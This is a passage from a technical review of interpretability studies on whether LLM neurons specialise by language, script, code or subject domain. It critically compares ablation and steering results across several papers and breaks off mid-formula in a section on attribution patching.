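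*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher average success rate, over 90%, but uses a weaker test. The study covered 18 languages and gave the model incomplete factual sentences. An intervention succeeded if it made the answer in the target language more likely relative to the same answer in the source language, so a rise from one in a million to two in a million would count. In Gemma-2-2B, even setting the English neurons to zero shifted the model toward the English answer on every Indonesian test sentence.

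Their translation results suggest that these neurons affect which language a model uses more than how well it uses that language. When the prompt did not name the target language, amplifying the Indonesian neurons in SeaLLMs-v3 7B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, raised its English-to-Indonesian score from 0.5 to 26.9 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. When the prompt asked for Indonesian, the model scored 30.0 without amplification and 30.6 with it. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and the test, while amplifying another language's neurons lowered it by up to 7.2 points.

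### CRANE: selection by contribution to the output

LAPE selects neurons by when they fire. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) instead estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the model's output score back through the layers, dividing it among the neurons so that the total stays the same. Each neuron gets a relevance value $R$ for every text.

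CRANE then selects neurons whose relevance in the target language has high kurtosis, compared with other neurons in the layer:

$$\text{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of $R$ and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. High kurtosis means that a few texts have extreme values. A neuron that makes the same contribution on half of a language's texts and none on the rest has a kurtosis of 1. One that contributes on a single text in a hundred has a kurtosis of 98, however small the contribution. The step from relevance to kurtosis therefore favors rare contributions over steady ones, although a language may depend more on the steady ones.

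Le and Li selected sets for English, Chinese and Vietnamese in LLaMA2-7B, zeroed them, and tested the model on multiple-choice questions: MMLU in English, C-Eval in Chinese and Belebele in Vietnamese. They summarized the damage in a score they call LangSpec-F1. Let $\Delta$ be the drop in accuracy on the target language, $M$ the largest drop on any other language, and $S$ the original accuracy on the target, with improvements counted as zero. Then

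$$P = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + M}, \qquad R_c = \frac{\Delta}{S}, \qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2 P R_c}{P + R_c}.$$

$P$ is higher when damage is confined to the target, and $R_c$ is higher when the damage is large. Ablating the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy on Vietnamese by 0.149, from 0.372, and on English by 0.106, the larger of the two other drops. This gives $P = 0.149/0.255 = 0.584$ and $R_c = 0.149/0.372 = 0.400$, for a score of 0.475. Equal damage to both languages would have given a $P$ of 0.5, so the score is due mostly to the size of the damage.

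The table lists all the sets, with the accuracy lost in percentage points. The intact model scored 45.8% on English, 34.7% on Chinese and 37.2% on Vietnamese.

| Set ablated | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, CRANE | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 0.333 |
| English, LAPE | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Random, same size | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.127 |
| Vietnamese, CRANE | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 0.475 |
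| Vietnamese, LAPE | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.000 |
| Random, same size | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.060 |
| Chinese, CRANE | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.078 |
| Chinese, LAPE | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.034 |
| Random, same size | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.153 |

LAPE's sets have almost no effect here, and their scores are near zero. Masking CRANE's English and Vietnamese sets does far more harm than masking random neurons, which is evidence that the model needs them. It is less clear that the model needs them for one language in particular. After subtracting the random baseline, masking the English set lowers performance by 7.7 points on English and 8.7 on Vietnamese, while masking the Vietnamese set lowers it by 9.7 on English and 13.7 on Vietnamese. Both do more harm to Vietnamese, which would also happen if Vietnamese were simply more fragile than English. Le and Li write that CRANE beats random masking in every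 setting, but its Chinese set scores 0.078, about half as much as random neurons, and masking it does more than twice as much harm to Vietnamese as to Chinese.

All three tests offer four answers per question, so guessing yields 25%. Before ablation, the model scores only 10 points above that in Chinese and 12 in Vietnamese, and ablating the Vietnamese set lowers its Vietnamese score to 22.3%, slightly below guessing. LangSpec-F1 does not account for the guessing level, so an ablation that reduced the model to guessing in all three languages would still score 0.53 as an "English" set, higher than any set in the table.

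### From the base model to the chat model

Le and Li then zeroed the same neurons in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a version of the model that Meta trained further for conversation. Zeroing the Vietnamese set still lowered performance on Vietnamese by 12.0 points, and on English and Chinese by only 2.9 and 2.2, for a score of 0.432. Zeroing the English set lowered performance on English by only 3.1 points, compared with 11.0 before, but still lowered it on Vietnamese by 7.0. Zeroing the Chinese set lowered performance on Chinese by 0.3 points and on Vietnamese by 3.3.

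The Vietnamese result suggests that some of the neurons keep their influence through further training. But Vietnamese suffered most under all three sets of neurons, and there is no random baseline for the chat model. On a scale from 1 to 10, the English set lowered the rating of open-ended Vietnamese answers from 7.0 to 3.2, while the Vietnamese set lowered it only to 4.9. The result is therefore better evidence that the neurons remain important than that they remain specific to one language.

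### Why perplexity and accuracy can disagree

Tang and colleagues found that the sets of neurons LAPE identifies were specific to their languages, while Le and Li found that these sets had almost no effect. The two studies used partly different models and numbers of languages, but their tests also differed. The same set of neurons can look essential when measured by perplexity and irrelevant when measured by multiple-choice questions.

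Perplexity depends on the probability of every token in a text, whereas a multiple-choice test depends only on which answer gets the highest score. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.4, three wrong answers 0.1 each, and all other words 0.3. If ablating some language neurons moves half of each answer's probability to words in other languages, the right answer falls to 0.2 and each wrong one to 0.05, so the model still picks the right answer. But if the probability of every token in a text halves in the same way, perplexity doubles.

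A model can also start answering incorrectly while its perplexity barely changes. Suppose the right answer is one token in a 200-token text, and its probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while that of a wrong answer rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so the model now answers incorrectly. If the probabilities of the text's other tokens stay the same, the loss on the answer token rises by 1.39 nats, but the average loss over the text rises by only 0.007 nats, which raises perplexity by 0.7%.

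*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaced the activations of LAPE's Japanese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with their averages on other languages. Loss on Japanese Wikipedia rose by 2.17 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by almost nine. Accuracy fell by only 6.2 points on Japanese Belebele questions, but by 23.6 points on math problems that required writing out a solution in Japanese. This is consistent with the neurons mattering more for producing Japanese than for understanding it, though math problems may also be more sensitive to damage of any kind.

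### Zeroing neurons or giving them another language's values

The same paper, published in 2026, presents a selection method called DLN that compares a neuron's whole activation distributions across languages instead of treating zero as the boundary between active and inactive. For each pair of languages, it measures the area shared by the neuron's two distribution curves, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never overlap. For each neuron, DLN splits the languages into two groups whose distributions overlap as little as possible, and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. It keeps the neurons with the least overlap, usually the lowest 1%.

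In Llama-3.1-8B, DLN assigned 2,972 neurons to a single language, and LAPE selected 4,587. Only 989 neurons were in both sets, 15% of all those selected by either method. The set of neurons considered specific to a language therefore depends heavily on how researchers define a neuron's response to that language.

Neurons are ablated after they are selected, so the ablation method does not change which neurons are selected, but it can greatly alter the measured effect. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats per token, on each language's Wikipedia text after ablating the neurons specific to that language.

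| Language | LAPE, zeroed | LAPE, other languages' average | DLN, zeroed | DLN, other languages' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Indonesian | 0.239 | 0.336 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

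Zeroing DLN's 188 English neurons suggests that they are useless, but replacing their activations with values from other languages suggests that they are essential. Their average activations on English text lie within about half a standard deviation of zero, so zeroing barely changes them, while their averages on other languages are about 1.6 standard deviations away. About 70% of them have a negative average on English, and LAPE misses most such neurons because it selects for frequent positive activations. Tang and colleagues had suggested that English needs few neurons of its own because it dominates the training data, but LAPE's definition of activity evidently accounts for part of the low count.

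Some of the larger effect, 1.47 nats, may come from what Li and Janson call spoofing, rather than from a loss of the model's ability to process English. The replacement may make the model treat English text as if it were in another language. Replacing the activations of the negative English neurons while activating the target language's neurons made the model switch from English to the target language 75% of the time, compared with 1% for LAPE's English neurons. The size of the shift cannot explain the damage, because shifting random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations raised the loss by an average of 0.013 nats, compared with 1.198 for the DLN neurons.

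DLN's damage matrices are still the best evidence here that languages are separable. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating one language's neurons raised the loss on other languages by an average of only 0.006 nats. Accuracy on Belebele fell by 4.9 points in the target language and, on average, did not change in the others. Accuracy on the math problems fell by 9.4 points in the target language and 0.2 in the others. Since this pattern holds with different languages as the target, it amounts to a double dissociation for many pairs of languages.

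Chinese is an exception. DLN found only 27 neurons specific to it, and ablating them had almost no effect. Another 232 neurons responded similarly to Chinese and Japanese, and ablating those raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Japanese also has neurons of its own, which DLN can ablate separately.

### Script and language

Chinese and Japanese are unrelated languages that share many written characters, which suggests that these neurons may respond to writing more than to language. Gurgurov and colleagues' counts for Llama-3.1-8B also suggest this. Languages in non-Latin scripts generally had more neurons than languages in the Latin script, such as 781 for Hindi and 1,492 for Tibetan, and shared few with them. Swedish and Danish, which are closely related and look similar in writing, shared 290 neurons, at least two thirds of each language's set.

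Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated the two explanations by changing the script while keeping the words the same. They used software to rewrite Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters, then ran LAPE on the original and romanized text. They compared the two sets of neurons by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. In Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity was typically below 0.3. The neurons for romanized text also had almost no overlap with those for English. Even removing the accent marks from romanized Hindi produced a largely different set of neurons.

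Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. In languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the similarity between the sets of neurons from normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7. So the neurons depend little on word order and much more on which characters and tokens appear.

Unfamiliar text could also explain the romanization result, since automatic transliteration may produce spellings that are rare in training data. But Verma and colleagues found that larger models (Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) could translate romanized text fairly well and still used largely separate neurons for it. Csordás and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small networks, which used separate weights for the same operation when its inputs and outputs were separate.

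Ablation gave some evidence that these surface-bound neurons matter. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the Hindi neurons that appeared with both normal and shuffled text multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons and 1.08 for Hindi neurons that appeared only with normal text. The effect was much smaller for English, where the corresponding figures were 1.12, 0.95 and 0.96.

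The results for neurons that appeared only with Hindi in its native script are harder to interpret. When Verma and colleagues set these neurons to their average activations on English, perplexity fell to 0.31 times its original value. They attribute the decrease to the model switching languages, because its output had become fluent English. In Llama-3-8B, ablating native-script Hindi neurons instead multiplied perplexity by 7.74. Without checking the language of the output, a reader could mistake either number for a measure of competence in Hindi.

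### Thresholds and programming languages

LAPE always selects a fixed percentage of neurons, so it cannot measure how many language-specific neurons a model has. When Gurgurov and colleagues raised the percentage from 1% to 5%, the number of German neurons in Llama-3.1-8B grew from 284 to 1,965, and the number of English ones from 61 to 151. Steering became more successful, but a looser threshold also makes ablation less specific. As Tang and colleagues ablated more French neurons, performance in Spanish worsened along with French. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, ablating the neurons DLN selected damaged the target languages 146 times as much as other languages at a threshold of 1.5%, and 69 times as much at 5%. These results show no natural boundary between neurons specific to a language and neurons that are only more active for it.

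In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found LAPE highly sensitive to its thresholds. They applied it to English and eleven programming languages in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The default settings gave very different numbers of neurons for each language, so the researchers selected about 400 per language, which at least makes the ablations comparable in size.

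Some programming languages had neurons that could be ablated with little harm to performance on the other languages, but C# and Java did not. Both resemble several of the other languages, and programming languages often share keywords such as `if`, `for` and `return`. A neuron that responds to these words cannot be specific to one language, so the result fits the evidence that language neurons respond to a language's written form. Neurons specific to one programming language tended to lie in the later layers.

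LAPE has trouble finding neurons that affect English without affecting other natural languages, but Kargaran and colleagues found English neurons whose ablation did little harm to code. A neuron that fires on English and French but not on Python counts as specific to English in their comparison, but would not if the comparison included French. LAPE's entropy also depends on which languages the researchers include. Damage matrices from 2026 provide a broader comparison because they cover English, code, Spanish and Chinese together.

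## Subject domains compared with languages and code

A Chinese text and a Spanish text share few tokens, while a biology question and a history question in English share most of their vocabulary and grammar. Armstrong and colleagues used the same procedure to compare four school subjects with one another, and then to compare English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, with 939,008 feed-forward neurons across the three.

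The subject domains were quantitative fields, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. Their questions came from standard multiple-choice tests. The English text came from Wikipedia, the code from a set of short Python problems, and the Spanish and Chinese from a translation corpus.

### Each neuron's share of activity

Let $M_d$ be a neuron's average absolute activation on domain $d$. Its share for that domain is

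$$\sigma_d = \frac{M_d}{\sum_{d'} M_{d'}} .$$

A neuron that responds equally to all four domains has a 25% share for each. Armstrong and colleagues set the threshold for strong selectivity at 60%. A neuron at that threshold is 4.5 times as active on one domain as it is on average across the other three.

No neuron in any model reached the 60% threshold for a subject. At least 99% of neurons stayed below 39%, so they were less than twice as active on any one subject as on the others on average. For languages and code, 1.14% of Qwen's neurons, 0.65% of Llama's and 0.84% of Mistral's exceeded the threshold.

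For the ablations, Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each domain. Four such sets cover about 8% of a model's neurons, so even for languages and code, at least 85% of the ablated neurons were below the 60% threshold.

The language and code sets hardly overlapped, with a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.0029 between any two, compared with about 0.01 for random sets of the same size. This follows from how the sets were defined and is not evidence of separate functions. A neuron's four shares add up to 100%, so a high share for one domain rules out a high share for another. Most pairs of subject sets overlapped just as little.

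### Damage to languages and code

Ablating the set for a language or for code raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.82 nats per token in Qwen, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral, after subtracting the effect of ablating a random set. The average effect on the other domains was −0.012, −0.060 and +0.006 nats. In all three models, ablating a domain's set damaged that domain far more than the others, which amounts to a double dissociation between the domains.

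The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral, where the loss rose by 8.58 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 5,000. The same ablation raised the loss on English by 0.013 nats. Ablating only 0.5% of the neurons (2,293) raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried larger sets, up to 20% of all neurons. Their introduction says the top 2% causes about 94% of the maximum damage on average, but their results say 72%, so the correct average is unclear. For Chinese in Mistral, the figure was 91.6%.

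The summary ratio for each matrix is the average damage on the diagonal divided by the average off it, and it reaches 595 to 1. In that highest case, Mistral's off-diagonal average is only 0.006 nats, so adding another 0.006 nats to it would halve the ratio. Differences that small mean little when the baseline is a single random set.

The damage increased with model size, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more on such neurons. But the three models come from different families, with different training data. They also tokenize text differently, so a nat per token isn't the same amount of damage in each. Chinese alone accounts for almost two thirds of Mistral's total, and Mistral's other three domains average about 1.63 nats, less than Qwen's average over all four.

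The Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers, while the English and code neurons were spread evenly through the network. Within layers, every block of 128 consecutive neurons contained at least one selective neuron, so compressing a model by storing entirely unselective blocks at lower precision would not work. However, the neurons in a functional group need not be next to each other.

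### Damage to school subjects

Ablating a subject's set lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, and on the other subjects by 3 to 8 points, again after subtracting the random baseline. Armstrong and colleagues call these matrices flat and report that the ratio of the two averages never exceeds 2.4. Their own ranges contradict that limit, because the model that lost the least on other subjects, 3.1 points, must have lost at least 12.1 points on the ablated subject, a ratio of at least 3.9.

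The matrices are therefore less uniform than the description suggests, but they also lack a clear diagonal. The elementary-science set harmed every subject, and each of the other three sets did about as much damage to its own subject as to the others. Elementary science alone may account for much of the gap between the averages.

Subjects were also scored by accuracy and languages by loss. Accuracy stops falling near the level of guessing, while loss can keep rising, so a ratio of 2.4 in accuracy is not on the same scale as a ratio of 595 in loss. Measuring loss on biology and history textbooks would allow a direct comparison. The difference in selectivity is unaffected, because Armstrong and colleagues calculated the shares the same way for both subjects and languages.

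### Why readable information need not have its own neurons

A probe, such as the simple classifier that recognized subjects with over 85% accuracy, can combine small differences across many neurons even if no single neuron is selective.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons. Half have an average activation of 1.1 on biology questions and 1.0 on history questions, and the other half have the reverse. Each neuron's activation varies independently from question to question with a standard deviation of 1. A single neuron identifies the subject correctly 52% of the time. A probe that adds the activations of the first half and subtracts those of the second is right 94% of the time, because its average output differs by 100 between the subjects, with a standard deviation of only about 32. No neuron has more than 53% of its average activation on one subject, and ablating any 20 neurons leaves the probe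 almost as accurate.

A probe can also detect information that the model does not use. Words such as "enzyme" or "treaty" are enough to identify a subject, and they leave traces in the activations even if the same neurons parse the question, retrieve a fact and compare the answers for both subjects. Ablation, unlike probing, measures what the model's later layers depend on.

Selecting neurons by activity could also have missed some that matter for one subject. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, instead estimated how much each neuron in Llama-2-7B contributed to the correct answer to a question. They discounted neurons that recurred across many questions, which left an average of 12 to 17 per question. Setting these to zero changed the probability of the correct answer 5.6 times as much for that question as for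 questions from unrelated subjects. Neurons selected for high activation had a ratio of 1.0, meaning no specificity.

This does not establish that any neurons are specific to biology. Chen and colleagues tested each set of neurons on the question used to identify it, so a set could affect that question but no others in biology. Using the same method, they also found a large gap between subjects and languages, for which the ratio was 36.0.

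### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems written in English. The table shows the percentage solved after each ablation.

| Neurons ablated | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
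| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Ablating the code neurons lowered accuracy by 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points relative to random ablation. Each figure in the table is based on 150 problems and has a standard error of up to about 4 points, so the effect is too large to be sampling error. Its exact size is less certain, because in Qwen the random set happened to raise accuracy, so the drop relative to the intact model is smaller, at 12.0 points.

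Ablating one domain's neurons hardly changed the average loss on the other domains' text, but ablating the code neurons removed about half or more of the models' ability to solve problems written in English. A near-zero entry for English in the damage matrices therefore shows only that the model still predicts Wikipedia text well. Other abilities it uses in English may be impaired.

One possible reason is that code and word problems use the same neurons for arithmetic. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each format, they ranked neurons in the later layers by how much replacing their activations changed the answer, then selected the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. Ablating these shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' ability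 to do the arithmetic, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that Llama-3-8B got right in Python but wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The experiment covers only single calculations with one-token answers. They also did not check whether the shared neurons are more active on code than on English, which Armstrong and colleagues require of their code neurons.

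The overlap does not seem to mean that models learn mathematics from code. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compared four models trained with and without code. Leaving out code changed GSM8K accuracy by between −1.5 and +3.3 points, while leaving out mathematical text lowered it by 16 to 29 points. The "code" neurons may respond to numbers and formal notation in general. Armstrong and colleagues did not include mathematical text in their four domains, and doing so would have lowered the code share of any neuron that responds to both code and mathematics.

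Their explanation for the Chinese results is weaker. Ablating the Chinese neurons lowered Llama's score by 10.0 points but Qwen's by only 1.3, and did not lower Mistral's. They attribute this to how much mathematics each model had seen in Chinese, but they assumed these amounts rather than measuring them. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, presumably saw the most. Llama's loss is also only about twice the standard error of the difference.

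### Whether separate tokens produce separate neurons

Armstrong and colleagues propose that a domain gets its own neurons only if its training text uses different tokens from other text. Training on Chinese would then adjust one set of weights and leave those for English mostly alone, whereas training on biology would adjust the same weights as training on physics. The proposal fits their results and also the finding by Verma and colleagues that a language's neurons change when its script does. But Armstrong and colleagues trained no model to test it, and languages differ in grammar and amount of training text as well as in tokens.

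Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, removed those differences by training models on two copies of English. The copies had identical words, grammar and segmentation, but their tokens were numbered differently, with no numbers in common. Gaber and colleagues added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as which products a fictional company sells. Some facts appeared up to 1,000 times in one copy and never in the other.

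Sharing was measured as the accuracy gained per exposure in the other copy, divided by the accuracy gained per exposure in the same copy. Full sharing would give 100%. The result was −2.6% in a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% in one with 7 billion, which is zero apart from noise. Forcing each pair of matching tokens to share half of their input vector raised the score to 82.7%. Separate tokens are therefore enough to keep knowledge apart, even when everything else about two languages is the same.

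In another version, both copies used the same token numbers, but each number stood for a different piece of text in each copy. The score was again −2.6%. Shared tokens help the model only when they mean the same thing in both languages. However, Gaber and colleagues did not examine individual neurons, so a model could be storing a fact twice in different neurons or in different combinations of the same ones.

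Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) examined the proposed mechanism more directly in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*. They also trained small models on two copies of English with separate vocabularies, then compared the weight changes that matching sentences in the two copies would cause. On a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones, the similarity was 0.07 with equal amounts of each copy and 0.53 with 90% of one copy and 10% of the other. The vocabularies were equally separate in both cases, so how separately a model learns two languages also depends on the balance of the training data, although Schäfer and colleagues could not confirm this effect for English and French.

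Programming languages are a natural comparison because they share keywords. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating C++-specific neurons lowered performance on Java by 35.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 23.6% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, as expected for languages with similar tokens. But ablating Python-specific neurons lowered performance on JavaScript by 77.6% in Llama and hardly at all in Qwen. Python and JavaScript are equally similar in both cases, so their tokens alone cannot explain the difference between the models.

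The claim that neurons specialize *only* where tokens differ is the least secure part of the proposal. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports neurons specific to physical and to social reasoning, although neither has a separate vocabulary as Chinese does. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that four broad subject categories are too few to rule out neurons for narrower topics. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on ordinary text and once with all the biology text encoded in its own separate tokens, and see whether biology neurons appeared only in the second case.

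### Modules found without labels

A search that starts from chosen domains can only find neurons for those domains. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used an algorithm to group neurons and prompts at the same time. They ran 7,000 prompts through three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded every feed-forward neuron's average absolute activation on each prompt. They then rescaled each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that constantly active neurons would not dominate.

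The algorithm divides the neurons from all layers into $K$ groups $U_1, \dots, U_K$ and the prompts into $K$ groups $S_1, \dots, S_K$. Each neuron group is paired with one prompt group to form a module. If $A_{ij}$ is neuron $i$'s rescaled activation on prompt $j$, the aim is to maximize the product of

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}} .$$

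The first factor is the average activation of neurons on their own module's prompts. The second is larger when modules are similar in size. For example, dividing 100 neurons and 100 prompts into two equal modules gives $B = 2{,}500$, while dividing them into one module with 90 of each and another with 10 of each gives about 198. The unequal division would need almost 13 times the average activation to match the equal division's score.

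The search starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module where that neuron raises the product most, then does the same for each prompt, and repeats both steps until no neuron or prompt moves.

With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, neurons were on average 0.70 standard deviations more active on their own module's prompts than on all prompts. Shuffling each neuron's values would reduce this figure to roughly 0.06, because an average of 700 random values is usually close to zero. Chance therefore cannot explain the neurons' strong patterns of joint activity. Standard k-means clustering found a nearly as strong pattern, at 0.64, but with less even modules.

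To test whether the modules are meaningful, Yu and colleagues described each prompt by the average activation of each module's neurons and trained a classifier to recognize seven functions, such as coding, translation and writing. With 15 modules in the largest model, the classifier was right on 82.4% of new prompts, compared with 71.3% to 79.1% for other clustering methods and 14% for guessing. This is another probe, so it shows only that the modules preserve readable information. Every clustering method preserved most of that information, so the advantage of these modules is small.

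To name each module, Yu and colleagues gave a language model the prompts that most activated that module and asked what the prompts had in common. The names included algorithmic programming, mathematics and writing. With 20 modules instead of 10, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues interpret this split as a hierarchy of functions, but the algorithm always returns as many modules as the user requests, and a language model can usually find some common theme in a set of prompts.

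Some modules reflect the form of a prompt at least as much as the ability it requires. One division into five modules produced groups for short, direct queries, non-English text, role-play instructions, creative writing, and programming problems. These groups fit the idea that neurons specialize by kind of text, though kinds of writing in the same language differ much less in their tokens than languages do.

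Yu and colleagues describe the modules as decoupled, but they produced this separation by assigning every neuron to exactly one module. They did not ablate any modules, so their experiments show co-activation across layers but not whether any module is necessary for its function, or whether removing one would leave the functions of the others intact.

The closest ablation test uses the same seven functions but selects neurons by label. For each function, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Configurable Foundation Models*, zeroed the 5% of neurons whose activity best predicted it and measured perplexity on all seven. The damage was generally greatest for the function whose neurons they had ablated. However, ablating the knowledge neurons in Llama-3-8B, or the translation neurons in Mistral-7B, substantially harmed every function. Xiao and colleagues suspect that these sets included neurons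 that are active on almost all text, which Armstrong and colleagues excluded. Xiao and colleagues give no random baseline.

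## Language, formal, physical and social reasoning in separate neurons

The human brain has separate networks of regions for language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people's minds. Han, Andreas and colleagues at MIT looked for the same division in six large dense models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, they report that the four kinds of task depend on largely different neurons. Two earlier studies had looked for parts of this division in smaller models.

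### Units that respond to sentences

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language network by finding regions that are more active when a person reads sentences than when they read made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models the same test, with 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. Their units were the individual numbers in the vector that each layer passes to the next, rather than feed-forward neurons. Llama-3-8B has 131,072 of these units.

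Researchers zeroed the 1% of units in Mistral-7B that responded most selectively to sentences. The model then continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but it still produced the familiar ending when they zeroed random units instead. Across ten models, zeroing even the most selective 0.125% of units clearly lowered average scores on language tests, while zeroing random units hardly changed them.

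The same approach worked less well for reasoning. Units that responded more strongly to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic were especially important for difficult math problems in three of ten models. Units that responded more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs were especially important for questions about false beliefs in four of ten. The language units were necessary in every model, but this does not make language separable because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model without these units cannot understand a question on any topic, so every ability fails.

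Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that these units form a language network. A search for large differences in activation tends to select the few units that a model needs for everything, whose activations can be up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a statistic that divides each difference by its variability, so units with large activations had no automatic advantage, but the ranking did not exclude them.

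### Circuits for grammar and circuits for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues compared five tasks that depend on the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five that use language for something else, such as tracking which box holds an object. They found a circuit for every task in each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A circuit here is a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that keeps at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carry activations from a misleading input.

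Circuits for two formal (grammatical) tasks had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.15, compared with 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. A single grammar network would make the formal circuits overlap heavily, so there was little sign of one. Every circuit included every feed-forward layer, so whole layers are too coarse a unit to separate these tasks.

They also measured how well one task's circuit performs another task:

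$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset},$$

where $m$ is the whole model's performance, $m_C$ is the performance of the circuit, and $m_\emptyset$ is the performance when everything carries the misleading activations. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 when the circuit came from one kind of task and the test from the other. These values are all low, but when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from single units, clustering the tasks by this measure separated formal from functional tasks completely. Circuits can therefore share the parts that matter most even if their membership mostly differs. Putting all reasoning into one category, however, leaves open whether different kinds of reasoning are separable.

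### Forty-six tasks made of minimal pairs

Han and colleagues used 8 language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and Python code), 9 physical reasoning tasks and 9 social reasoning tasks. Each task consists of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem with a small difference that changes the correct answer.

| Domain | Original | Alternative | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The actresses … | The actress … | stand / stands |
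| Formal | 132 − 129 = | 130 − 129 = | 3 / 1 |
| Physical | A rubber duck dropped into a bath | An iron chain dropped into a pool | floats / sinks |
| Social | Ali just won the competition. | Ali just lost the competition. | joyful / sad |

The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each model, Han and colleagues kept only the pairs it answered correctly in both versions, and only the tasks where it did so for at least 60% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This left 35 to 46 of the 46 tasks, depending on the model.

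### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates how much each neuron contributes to an answer, for all neurons at once. Measuring a neuron's contribution directly would mean running the model on the alternative problem, giving that neuron its activation from the original problem, and seeing how far the answer shifts. Each neuron would need its own run, and the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million feed-forward neurons.

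Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the alternative one. If $z_i$ is neuron $i$'s activation, the estimated effect is

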